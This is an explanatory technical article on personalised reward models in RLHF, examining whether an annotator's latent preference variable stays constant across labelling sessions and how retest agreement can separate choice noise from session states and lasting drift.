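# Does an annotator's latent preference variable stay fixed across time and labelling sessions?

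## What is a per-annotator latent preference variable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes an AI system, most often a chatbot, using people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes it as bringing together philosophy, economics, optimal control and reinforcement learning, each with its own idea of what a preference is.

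A per-annotator latent preference variable, written z, is a number or a list of numbers that represents one annotator's preferences inside a reward model. It is called "latent" because software estimates it from the annotator's labels rather than observing it directly. Designers add z because people disagree about what makes a good answer. Some designs use a single z for all of a person's labels, whether those labels come from one afternoon or from several months, which is reasonable only if the person's preferences don't change over that time.

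### From one label to a reward model

In an example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator compares two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, and that choice is one label. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale. But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces this rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so strong and weak preferences look the same in the training data.

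The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward r. Training it on labels requires a rule for how rewards turn into choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the long answer has a reward of 2.1 and the short one a reward of 0.7, the difference is 1.4, and the probability that the annotator picks the long answer is about 0.80. A difference of zero gives 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that rewards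 of 100 and 50 therefore fit the labels exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

For each labelled pair, the training software computes both rewards and uses the formula to calculate the probability of the annotator's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the predicted probability of choosing the long answer is 0.80, the loss is 0.22 if the annotator chose it and 1.62 if the annotator chose the short one. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. Over many labels, the predicted probabilities come to match the frequencies in the data as closely as the network can fit them.

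Under the formula, an annotator can choose inconsistently even if their rewards stay fixed. When their rewards for two answers differ by 1.4, they still pick the less preferred answer about one time in five.

### Two annotators and one reward

Suppose that Ines likes short answers and Tomas likes long ones. For the pair about Paris, Ines's reward for the short answer is 1.4 higher than her reward for the long one, and Tomas's is 1.4 lower. Ines therefore picks the short answer 80% of the time and Tomas 20%. If engineers pool equal numbers of their labels without names, the short answer wins half the comparisons, and the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. The model then predicts a 50% chance that each of them picks the short answer, which is wrong for both. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for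 LLM Personalization*, give the same case with a formal and a casual answer. If there are three annotators like Ines for every one like Tomas, the short answer wins about 65% of the time, the fitted difference is about 0.62 in its favour, and the chatbot learns to give short answers to everyone.

"Averaging" describes this only roughly when there are many possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that training on pooled comparisons of randomly drawn pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. This ranking can differ from one based on the annotators' mean reward. In their basic setting, each annotator always picks the answer with the higher reward, so a small difference in reward counts as much as a large one.

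A pooled 0.50 is also ambiguous, because it can come from two annotators who don't care about length or from two who care a good deal but in opposite directions, like Ines and Tomas.

The remedy is to give the reward a second argument. The model computes r(response, z) in place of r(response), with a separate z for each annotator, and the choice rule keeps its form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A, z) - r(B, z)\big)$$

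Poddar and colleagues, who use this formula in Variational Preference Learning, define z as the hidden context that affects an annotator's reward function. It might represent the person's lived experience or the style of response they prefer.

A set of weights is one simple form of z. In Lee and colleagues' design, the network scores every response on several shared qualities, such as conciseness or formality, and each person has weights on those qualities that add up to one. The person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores. If brevity and detail were the only two qualities, the short answer might score 2 and 0 on them and the long answer 0 and 2. If Ines's weights are 0.85 on brevity and 0.15 on detail, her rewards are 1.7 for the short answer and 0.3 for the long one, again a difference of 1.4. Tomas's weights are the reverse of hers. A real model learns the qualities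 during training, and they need not match anything with a name.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use z more broadly, for any information that affects a label but does not reach the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity and the day of the week, if it influences what people prefer. The mathematics therefore doesn't tie z to a person. An engineer could give an annotator a single z, or one for Monday and another for Thursday.

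### The same annotator on Monday and Thursday

Suppose Ines labels for an hour on Monday morning and another hour on Thursday afternoon. Each hour is a session. A few pairs appear in both sessions, including the two answers about Paris. She picks the short answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday.

Part of the variation in her labels is choice noise, the randomness that remains when z is constant. It affects each label independently, so a stray answer on one pair doesn't help predict the next.

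She may also have had a session state, a temporary departure of z from her usual value. Perhaps she spent Thursday morning fixing a problem caused by a one-line email, and wanted detailed explanations for the rest of the day. The same departure would affect all her labels from Thursday's session, but be gone by the following week.

Drift is a change in z that persists or accumulates over time. For example, after some weeks in a new job, Ines may have come to want more detail, both on Thursday and afterwards.

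Psychologists make the same division when they give people a questionnaire repeatedly. According to latent state-trait theory, as Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman (2016), in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, set it out, a person's scores can vary over time because of long-term change in a trait, short-term fluctuation that belongs to the situation, or random measurement error. Their basic equation for a score Y on item i at time t is

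$$Y_{it} = T_i + \delta_i\, SR_t + e_{it}$$

where T is the stable trait, SR is the state residual (the person's true departure from the trait on that occasion), δ is the strength with which the item responds to that departure, and e is error. For drift, the trait itself has to take different values in different periods. Nobody needs to know what was special about Thursday. The tutorial *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains that researchers can treat the occasion as a random situation and let the state residual capture its effect.

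Carried over to reward models, the idea splits z in session s into two parts:

$$z_s = m_s + u_s$$

The first part, m, is the annotator's usual value, and the second, u, is the session state. Drift is a change in m. Choice noise is not in this equation because it enters later, when the Bradley–Terry formula turns rewards into a probability and the annotator gives one answer or the other.

State and drift differ in how long they last, but there is no sharp line between them. Geiser and colleagues note that a departure from someone's general mood typically lasts at least a few hours, so measurements close together in time can share it. An annotator may therefore have nearly the same u in sessions just before and just after lunch.

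### Four accounts of a reversed label

The simplest explanation is that nothing about Ines, including her z, changed between Monday and Thursday, and choice noise produced the answer she gives one time in five. If she picks the short answer with probability 0.80 each time, two independent choices will disagree with probability 2 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 32%. If she is indifferent between the two answers, that probability rises to 50%. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that anything about her changed.

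Suppose a temporary state lowers Ines's weight on brevity from 0.85 to 0.40 during Thursday's session. Her reward for the short answer is now 0.4 below that for the long one, so she picks the short answer with probability 0.40. The same shift affects every other pair in the session that trades brevity against detail. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of how preferences form and change, lists hunger, arousal and scarcity among the conditions that alter what people want in the moment.

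With **lasting drift**, her weight falls to the same 0.40 and stays there. Kanwal and Tran treat slower changes of this kind separately, such as when people reorder their priorities as their roles and goals change over a lifetime. Drift and a session state give identical probabilities for every pair on Thursday and differ only in later sessions.

**A preference may not exist before the question.** The other accounts all assume that Ines has some z for the label to reflect. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic sets out a different view, that people often build a preference as they answer. He opens with Tversky and Thaler's comparison to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the third umpire's view, Ines had no ranking of the two answers on Monday morning. She made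 one from whatever the comparison brought to mind, and on Thursday it brought something else to mind.

With the numbers above, the probability that Ines picks the short answer runs as follows.

| Account | Monday | Thursday | Following Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant z with choice noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporary session state | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Lasting drift | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
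| No settled preference | set by the cues of the moment | set by the cues of the moment | set by the cues of the moment |

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, distinguishes two situations that the last row covers. In a constructed preference, the annotator weighs real considerations but has no fixed way of weighing them, so the label carries partial information. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it. A choice between two routine greetings could be a non-attitude.

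One could fairly object that this account adds nothing to choice noise. If Ines picks the short answer in 75% of contexts, we can call that a weak preference and put 0.75 into the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right reading of a constructed preference. They reply that the same formula also fits cases where there is no preference to find, and cases where the answers follow the wording or order of the options, which a reward model should not learn.

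The account also overlaps with session state, since a cue that stays in mind for an hour affects a whole session. But under session state, Ines has a usual value to return to once the cue has gone, whereas she may have none if she constructs her preferences each time. More than one account can hold for the same person. For example, Ines might have firm views on length and none on greetings. Researchers need repeated items and several sessions to tell the accounts apart, because one reversed label is compatible with all of them.

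### Why later sessions depend on the answer

A personalised model uses what it inferred in earlier sessions to shape its answers in later ones. The annotator is often the assistant's user, labelling for their own benefit. In Poddar and colleagues' method, a user labels a small set of pairs, and the system infers z from them and then acts on it. Lee and colleagues store the weights of users who were in the training data and apply them directly. If Ines labelled pairs on Monday, the weights learned from those labels shape the answers she gets on Thursday.

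*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. In a later conversation she mentions exploring local bakeries, and later still she says that she has come to enjoy something sweet. An assistant that recommends savoury food all three times remembers her original preference correctly, but its first recommendation is sound, its second is doubtful, and its third is out of date.

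How an engineer should handle a reversed label depends on the explanation for it. If the cause is choice noise, collecting more labels is enough, because the errors are independent and average out. If the cause is a session state, more labels from the same Monday don't help, because they all share the same shift, but labels from other days do. Under drift, labels become more misleading as they age, and a model that weights them all equally will lag behind the person's current preferences. If Ines had no settled preference, more labels would make the estimate of her z more precise, but z still wouldn't describe a real preference of hers. For that reason, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that engineers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before fitting a reward model to each one.

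## Where do reward models assume that the variable is fixed?

Fixed-latent models assume that an annotator's preferences stay the same, although no equation states this outright. The assumption lies in how many values of z each person gets and in what the software leaves out when it estimates them. This section starts with Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, because several later models build on it.

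### Variational Preference Learning, step by step

The method trains two networks together. An encoder estimates z from a set of one annotator's labels, and a decoder uses z to score new responses.

Suppose Ines has labelled eight pairs, the usual number in Poddar and colleagues' language experiments. A pretrained language model first converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder combines the numbers for each pair with her choice to produce one summary. A self-attention layer, which weighs each summary in light of the others, then merges all eight into a normal distribution over z, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The software draws a value of z from this distribution and attaches it to both responses in a new pair. The decoder gives each response a reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the rewards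 into a probability for the choice Ines made.

The training objective comes from the probability of all her labels together. If she has given N labels, y₁ to y_N, on pairs (A₁, B₁) to (A_N, B_N), that probability is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \int p(z)\,\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid A_n, B_n, z)\;dz$$

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before any labels come in. It is often a standard normal distribution. The product multiplies the probabilities of the separate labels, and the integral averages over every value that z might have. Computing this integral for a neural network is impractical, so the method maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

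$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_N) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid A_n,B_n,z)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

D stands for Ines's labels and q(z | D) for the encoder's distribution. The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Its first term is the label likelihood, which is high when the encoder's values of z make her choices probable. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. If z is a single number, the prior is standard normal, and the encoder's distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The penalty is 0.82 for an estimate with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and zero for one that matches the prior.

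The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the inequality is guaranteed only when β is at least 1. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the same objective but averages over labels instead of summing, which changes only the scale of β. Engineers often choose values much smaller than 1. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 for one of their language datasets and zero for the other, which removed the penalty. Lowering β lets annotators differ more from the average person, but the model still assumes that each annotator's z stays fixed over time.

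### Where time drops out

The assumption is in the first equation, where a single integral over z stands outside the product. Every label shares the same z, and given that z the labels are independent. If Ines's labels came from S sessions and z could differ between them, the equation would need a value for each session:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \int p(z_1,\dots,z_S)\,\prod_{s=1}^{S}\;\prod_{n \in s} p(y_n \mid A_n, B_n, z_s)\;dz_1\cdots dz_S$$

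Variational Preference Learning is the special case in which z₁ to z_S are all equal.

Labels that are independent given z can still be evidence about each other. If Ines picks a short answer, that is evidence about her z, so the model should expect more short choices from her. With one z, this connection is equally strong for labels a minute apart and labels a year apart. If she had session states, it would be stronger within a session than between sessions, and if she drifted, it would weaken as the gap between labels grew. Researchers can therefore test the assumption with repeated measurements.

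The encoder could not detect such a pattern, because its input contains responses and choices but no dates. It also treats the labels as a set, so shuffling them leaves the estimate of z unchanged. The estimate would be the same whether Ines chose short responses for six months and then long ones for six months, or alternated between them all year.

Training also encourages the network to treat an annotator's variable as fixed. Poddar and colleagues make four or eight copies of each labelled pair and give each copy a different random sample of the same annotator's labels as context. The network has to predict the same choice from every sample, so it learns to pick out what the samples have in common.

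In the last step, deployment, the assistant acts on a z estimated from the user's earlier labels. Poddar and colleagues point out that the only extra requirement over ordinary RLHF is several labels from the same person, which are easy to get when annotators answer in batches. But a batch will often come from one session. The encoder then estimates m + u, the person's usual value plus that session's state, and the assistant keeps using that estimate when u no longer applies.

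None of this matters if the decoder ignores z, which Kim and Kim call posterior collapse. They test for it by reversing all of an annotator's labels to create a fictitious person with the opposite tastes. On a simple dataset about pets, an encoder built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B gave the two people means of opposite sign, as it should. One built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B gave them almost identical distributions. Researchers should run this check before using inferred values of z as evidence of stability. If Ines's z is the same on Monday and Thursday, her preferences may not have changed, or the encoder may have collapsed and would return the same value for Tomas too.

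Newer methods still represent each person's preferences with a single latent variable, z. *VISTA* (2026) infers z from a person's answers to a few survey questions, refines it with 100 optimisation steps against those answers, and uses it to predict the person's answers to other questions. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) gives each user one continuous vector.

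### One weight vector per annotator

Other models have no encoder, or a much simpler z, and make the same assumption more openly. In a low-rank model, z is a set of weights on a few shared scoring functions, like Ines's weights on brevity and detail. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward of annotator i for a response x as

$$r_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x)$$

where R₁ to R_K are the shared functions and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. They describe the weight vector as "inherent to the user". For a new person, the software keeps the shared functions as they are and chooses the weights that minimise the total Bradley–Terry loss over that person's labels. The total is a plain sum, so the order of the labels has no effect and an old label counts as much as a new one. Take Ines's weight on brevity from the earlier example, and suppose that it was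 0.85 for half of her labels and 0.40 for the other half. The best single weight would be about 0.60, which was never her actual weight.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide the weights into two parts:

$$w_i = \bar{w} + d_i$$

This resembles the division of z into a usual value and a session state, but the differences are between people rather than occasions. The first part is shared by the whole population, and the second is one person's deviation from it, which applies to all of that person's labels. Weights can also be negative here, so one annotator can reward a quality that another penalises.

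Lee and colleagues estimate a distribution for each annotator, from which they derive the weights. Each label n gives its own normal distribution, with mean μₙ and variance σₙ², and the software multiplies these together:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \sum_{n} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu_i = \sigma_i^2 \sum_{n} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

If every label has a variance of 1, ten labels reduce the variance of the annotator's estimated preference to 0.1 and a hundred reduce it to 0.01, because each label counts as independent evidence about one constant. Ten labels from a single afternoon therefore narrow the estimate as much as ten from ten different weeks, even though the afternoon's labels share a session state.

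The formula for the variance also leaves out the means, so if ten of Ines's labels point towards brevity and ten towards detail, the variance around the midpoint can be as small as it would be if all twenty agreed. In practice the encoder can give individual labels larger variances. Lee and colleagues report more uncertainty for a person whose ten choices ranged over five styles than for one who mostly kept to two, and they attribute the difference to more diverse preferences. But someone who liked one style in spring and another in autumn could produce the same ten labels. Lee and colleagues list adapting to evolving preferences as future work.

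Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) make the strictest version of this assumption in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Their method represents each person with a written description in a prompt rather than a vector. But their formal problem statement gives every user one hidden reward function and defines a label as the sign of the difference between two rewards. Taken literally, this definition rules out even choice noise, so Ines could never have reversed her answer about Paris. It is an idealisation, since Ryan and colleagues elsewhere call a label an uncertain observation of the true preference.

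*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which starts from the same weighted sum as LoRe. It looks for starting weights that the software can quickly adapt to any person. During training, the software takes one step from the starting weights using 10% of an annotator's labels, then tests the adapted weights on the other 90%. It uses the errors on that 90% to improve both the starting weights and the shared functions. The system adapts the weights to a new user once, and can then store and reuse them.

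The method also gives extra influence to people whose labels it still predicts badly after adapting, whom Cai and colleagues describe as having unique or inconsistent feedback. Someone whose preferences changed between the 10% and the 90% would fall into this group, so training would put more emphasis on fitting them with constant weights.

### Hidden context without a constant person

Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose broader z need not belong to a person, call it hidden context. If 𝒟 is the distribution of hidden contexts, then

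$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[O(A,B,z)\big]$$

where O is 1 if A has the higher reward under z, 0 if B does, and ½ if they tie. Each comparison gets its own draw of z, and nothing requires two comparisons by the same annotator to share one.

This framework can include a temporary state if we let z stand for both the annotator and that day's mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can also include choice noise, by making z a separate random error for each response. This gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

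Recovering the annotator's state is difficult. Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of rewards, for example a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Suppose that in one office Ines always prefers short answers and Tomas always prefers long ones. In another office, both prefer short answers in half of their sessions and long ones in the rest. The short answer wins half the comparisons in both offices, so the method learns the same wide distributions and cannot distinguish stable disagreement between people from change within them.

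Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment on chatbot data has the same limit. Annotators had judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from the responses rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data when each was taken alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that hidden context affects the labels, but the researchers knew what that context was only because they had combined the data themselves.

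They also prove that hidden context can be harmless. If it adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's reward, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward. A session state that changes the weight on brevity violates independence, because it raises or lowers the rewards of all short answers together.

An engineer could combine the two approaches by giving the model the annotator's identity and leaving only the session hidden. The model would then output a distribution of rewards for each person, which would be wide for someone whose preferences vary. The distribution would still not separate session states from drift or choice noise.

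### Simulated annotators who never change

Much of the evidence for these models comes from simulated annotators. Poddar and colleagues used them because large datasets of diverse real users' opinions did not yet exist. In their Pets dataset, both types of annotator like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. In UltraFeedback-P, built from an existing set of scored responses, each annotator cares about one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty, and always chooses the response that scores higher on it. In their robot simulations, each user's preferences are also constant, such as a fixed ranking of five places to put a bowl.

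| Data | Annotators | Labels per annotator | What decides a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (Poddar and colleagues) | 2 simulated types | 1 to 4 as context | a constant ranking of four animals |
| UltraFeedback-P (Poddar and colleagues) | 2 or 4 simulated types | 2 to 8 as context | the score on one constant attribute |
| PersonalLLM, as Bose and colleagues use it | 2,000 simulated | 45, or 9 for a new person | constant weights on ten existing reward models |
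| Persona test (Eldagla and colleagues) | 60 simulated | 240 on average | constant weights on ten concepts |
| Reddit TLDR, as Bose and colleagues use it | 40 real workers | 100 or 150, or 50 for a new person | the worker's judgement |
| PRISM, as Bose and colleagues use it | 1,286 real participants | about 4 | the participant's judgement |

Fixed-latent models do well on the simulated data. On UltraFeedback-P with two types of annotator, Poddar and colleagues' method predicted 75% of choices with GPT-2 as the language model, while a single shared reward model predicted 50%. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, a person's own weights beat another person's by 40 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the software can recover a constant z when there is one, but not that people have one, because the researchers wrote the constant into the data. A model that allowed z to change would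 gain nothing on such a benchmark, even if real people's preferences change a lot.

Poddar and colleagues tested their method with less reliable annotators by reversing some of the labels that the encoder receives. The method still beat the alternatives with 25% of the labels reversed, but its advantage disappeared at 50%, where the labels carried no information. Longer contexts made the method more robust, as one would expect when errors are independent. Reversing scattered labels imitates choice noise rather than drift. A researcher could imitate drift by having a simulated annotator choose by helpfulness for the first half of the labels and by honesty for the second, but none of the simulated annotators in the table changes in this way.

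Real annotators' preferences can change, but the usual experiments with them would hide it. The 40 workers in Reddit TLDR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, gave about 4,000 labels each. At a minute per label, that is roughly 67 hours of work, so the labels must come from many sessions. Bose and colleagues split the data into training and test sets at random, 20 times. If a worker's preferences had changed halfway through, both sets would mix early and late labels, and the change would look like noise. Training on the early labels and testing on the late ones could reveal it.

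Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that Meta Reward Modeling assumes preferences stay static during adaptation, whereas real preferences may change with context or over the long term. They write that handling these changes would require continual adaptation and datasets that record how feedback varies over time, but existing benchmarks mainly offer "static snapshots of user preferences".

### The case for a constant z

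The best defence of the assumption is that most people give very few labels. Ryan and colleagues often have only 5 to 15 pairs per person to learn from. In their benchmark of real conversations, the median user contributed 7 pairs in the part from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 22 in the part from PRISM, an international study of chatbot feedback.

Treating an annotator's preference as constant can give more accurate estimates even when the preference varies. Suppose Ines labels four similar pairs in each of five sessions and picks the short answer 80% of the time on average. If her probability of picking it never changes, an estimate from one session's four labels has a typical error of 0.20, and an estimate from all twenty has a typical error of 0.09. If her probability does vary between sessions, the pooled estimate misses that variation, but it is still more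 accurate for any one of those sessions until the standard deviation between sessions exceeds about 0.18, which would be a large swing. With forty labels per session, that threshold falls to about 0.06.

Treating the variable as constant also makes sense for forecasting. Nobody knows what state Ines will be in next week, so if her departures from her usual value are temporary, that value is a sensible guess. Estimating it requires labels from several sessions, and this approach doesn't help with drift.

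Results on real data suggest that a few labels may not be enough to estimate even one z per person. When Eldagla and colleagues used five labels to fit a new person's deviation, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than when they used the population's weights. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that a single shared Bradley–Terry model predicted 64.4% of choices, compared with 64.3% for Variational Preference Learning, 63.0% for LoRe, and 64.9% for Meta Reward Modeling with the same type of input. Bose and colleagues had reported 71% for LoRe on PRISM, with about four labels per person, but Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with them, say a bug in the data preparation affected the reported figures.

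Scarce data isn't the whole explanation, though. Eldagla and colleagues also looked at 141 people with at least 200 pairs each in Community Alignment, another large preference dataset, and the individual weights still added nothing. Their method can find individual preferences that are strong and constant, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they planted an artificial one in the PRISM data. They caution that it may have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form. Preferences that changed between conversations could explain the result, but so could ordinary agreement between people, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

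The defence is weakest for paid annotators. The Reddit TLDR workers labelled thousands of pairs each, but the experiments used at most 150 pairs per worker for training. Cai and colleagues say they set this limit to reflect how little feedback a typical user gives. Workers like these provide enough labels to estimate z separately in different periods and check whether it changes.

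## How can a changed preference be told apart from a noisy answer?

Researchers can check whether an annotator's z changes by showing them the same pair of responses more than once. Retest agreement is the share of repeated pairs that get the same answer both times. Choice noise also lowers this share, so researchers first need to work out how much disagreement a constant z would produce.

### Reversals under a constant z

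Suppose an annotator prefers response A with probability p each time. Two answers match if both are A, which has probability p², or if both are B, which has probability (1−p)². So

$$\text{retest agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

Ines's p for the pair about Paris is 0.80, so two of her answers would match 68% of the time. At p = 0.90, they would match 82% of the time. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A constant p of 0.80 would produce this apparent unreliability.

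Under the formula, a constant p can't produce agreement below 50%, so a rate that stayed well below 50% over many repeats would be evidence of change. Any single rate above 50% is consistent with some constant p, so it can't show whether the preference changed or the answers were noisy.

### Comparing one session with another

Two rates can do better, if one comes from repeats within a session and the other from repeats in different sessions. Let p take the value pₛ in session s, with mean p̄ and variance V over sessions. Two answers in the same session share the same pₛ. The average of pₛ² is p̄² + V, so

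$$A_{\text{within}} = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p) + 2V$$

If the answers come from two sessions whose values of p are independent, the average of the product is just p̄², and

$$A_{\text{across}} = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

The difference is 2V. It is zero if p is constant, however noisy the annotator is, because noise lowers both rates equally.

For example, suppose Ines's reward for the short answer is on average 1.4 higher than for the long one, and each session shifts that difference by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The difference is then 2.4 or 0.4, and p, the probability that she chooses the short answer, is 0.917 or 0.599. Two choices from the same session agree 84.7% of the time when p is 0.917 and 51.9% when it is 0.599, which averages to 68.3%. Two choices from different sessions agree 63.3% of the time. A constant p of 0.80 would produce almost the same agreement within a session,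 so a researcher who repeated pairs only within sessions would see nothing unusual.

A gap of five percentage points is hard to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of repeated pairs of each kind is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{A_w(1-A_w) + A_a(1-A_a)}{(A_w - A_a)^2}$$

where A with subscript w is agreement within sessions and A with subscript a is agreement across them. Here n is roughly 1,400. The number depends heavily on the size of the shift and on how close the two responses are to begin with.

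| Usual difference in reward | Shift in each session | Agreement within a session | Agreement across sessions | Repeated pairs needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | ±0.5 | 68.1% | 66.9% | about 21,600 |
| 1.4 | ±1 | 68.3% | 63.3% | about 1,400 |
| 1.4 | ±2 | 74.0% | 55.2% | about 100 |
| 0 | ±1 | 60.7% | 50.0% | about 340 |
| 3 | ±1 | 87.7% | 87.2% | about 65,500 |

Halving the shift makes the required sample about fifteen times larger. Close calls are much more informative than easy ones, because a change of 1 in the reward difference hardly affects a choice that Ines already makes 95% of the time. But the pair should be one where the choice is close because two things she cares about favour different responses. If she doesn't care about either response, a change in her weights won't affect her answer.

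These numbers are calculated as if the repeated pairs were independent, which is optimistic. If Ines sees a pair twice on Monday and twice on Thursday, her four answers give two comparisons within sessions and four across them, but all six reuse the same answers. Monday's shift also affects all of Monday's comparisons, so 1,400 pairs from two sessions would reveal little about how much her sessions vary in general. Researchers can pool many annotators and items if the same people and items contribute to both rates. Otherwise, easier items in one group could produce a gap by themselves.

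Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, make a similar comparison for choices between gambles. For them, a true change of preference is a change in how someone evaluates, weighs or combines information, while an error comes from misreading or misremembering the problem, adding wrongly or pressing the wrong button. Each problem appears at least twice in every session, and in their basic model all reversals within a session are due to error. If e is the probability of an error, the reversal rate within a session is 2e(1−e). Someone who reverses 18% of answers within a session therefore has an error rate of 10%, and any reversals between sessions beyond that 18% count as changes of preference.

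This idea of error is narrower than choice noise, which also covers wavering between two answers that are nearly equal in reward. But both approaches assume that preferences stay fixed within a session, and both need a lot of data. *Individual true and error model* (2020) notes that such experiments often take several sessions of an hour or more, especially when researchers want to analyse individuals separately.

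### Agreement that falls with time

The comparison so far can show that p varies between sessions, but not whether it returns to an earlier value. To find that out, researchers need to measure how agreement depends on the time between sessions.

Suppose Ines has ten weekly sessions, and her probability of picking the short answer drops from 0.80 to 0.40 after the fifth and stays there. Two sessions a week apart are usually on the same side of the change, and her answers in them agree 58% of the time on average. Two sessions five weeks apart are always on opposite sides, and agreement falls to 44%, below the 50% minimum for a constant probability. If her probability were instead 0.80 or 0.40 at random in each session because of a temporary state, agreement between sessions would average 52% at every distance. Agreement that keeps falling as the gap grows therefore points to drift rather than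 temporary session states.

Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, turned this idea into a test that needs fairly little data. The paper applies it to an experiment in which 18 people faced the same ten choices between gambles 20 times each, mixed in with other choices. For each pair of the 20 rounds, Birnbaum counted how many of the ten answers differed, then correlated the average count with the number of rounds between them. To see what chance alone would produce, Birnbaum shuffled each person's 20 answers to each choice 100,000 times and recalculated the correlation. Shuffling is valid because the order of the answers carries no information if p is constant.

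The correlation was positive for 15 of the 18 people, meaning that rounds further apart differed more, and six of the 18 correlations were statistically significant. The correlation was 0.91 for one person, whose first three or four rounds resembled one another and differed from most of the later rounds.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, disputed the result, arguing that the false-positive rate of Birnbaum's tests is unknown and depends on the choice probabilities and on how researchers code the answers. People with significant results on these gambles also did not reliably have them on two other sets from the same experiment. The data passed a different test, which counts reversals between neighbouring presentations of the same problem. Twenty presentations give 19 neighbouring pairs. If the choice probability θ is constant, each pair has a 2θ(1−θ) chance of a reversal, as in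 the retest formula, so the expected number of reversals is 38θ(1−θ). About 3% of the tests found a significant departure from that number, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

Passing that test is weak evidence that p is constant, though, because drift affects neighbouring answers least. Suppose p was 0.917 for the first ten presentations of a gamble and 0.599 for the last ten. The formula would predict 7.0 reversals from the overall average, while the true expected number would be 6.1, with a standard error of 2.1. A test on one gamble would nearly always miss a change of that size. The failure to replicate for individuals would also be expected from tests with little power, even if the drift were real. The count of 15 positive correlations out of 18 is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on the choice of significance threshold.

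All of this took place in a single sitting of about 800 choices, which is the more important detail for reward models. If these people's preferences did drift, they drifted within a session. Reversals within a session would then not be pure noise, as is assumed, and the gap between the two agreement rates would be too small. A researcher can check for this by comparing repeats that are close together within a session with repeats that are far apart.

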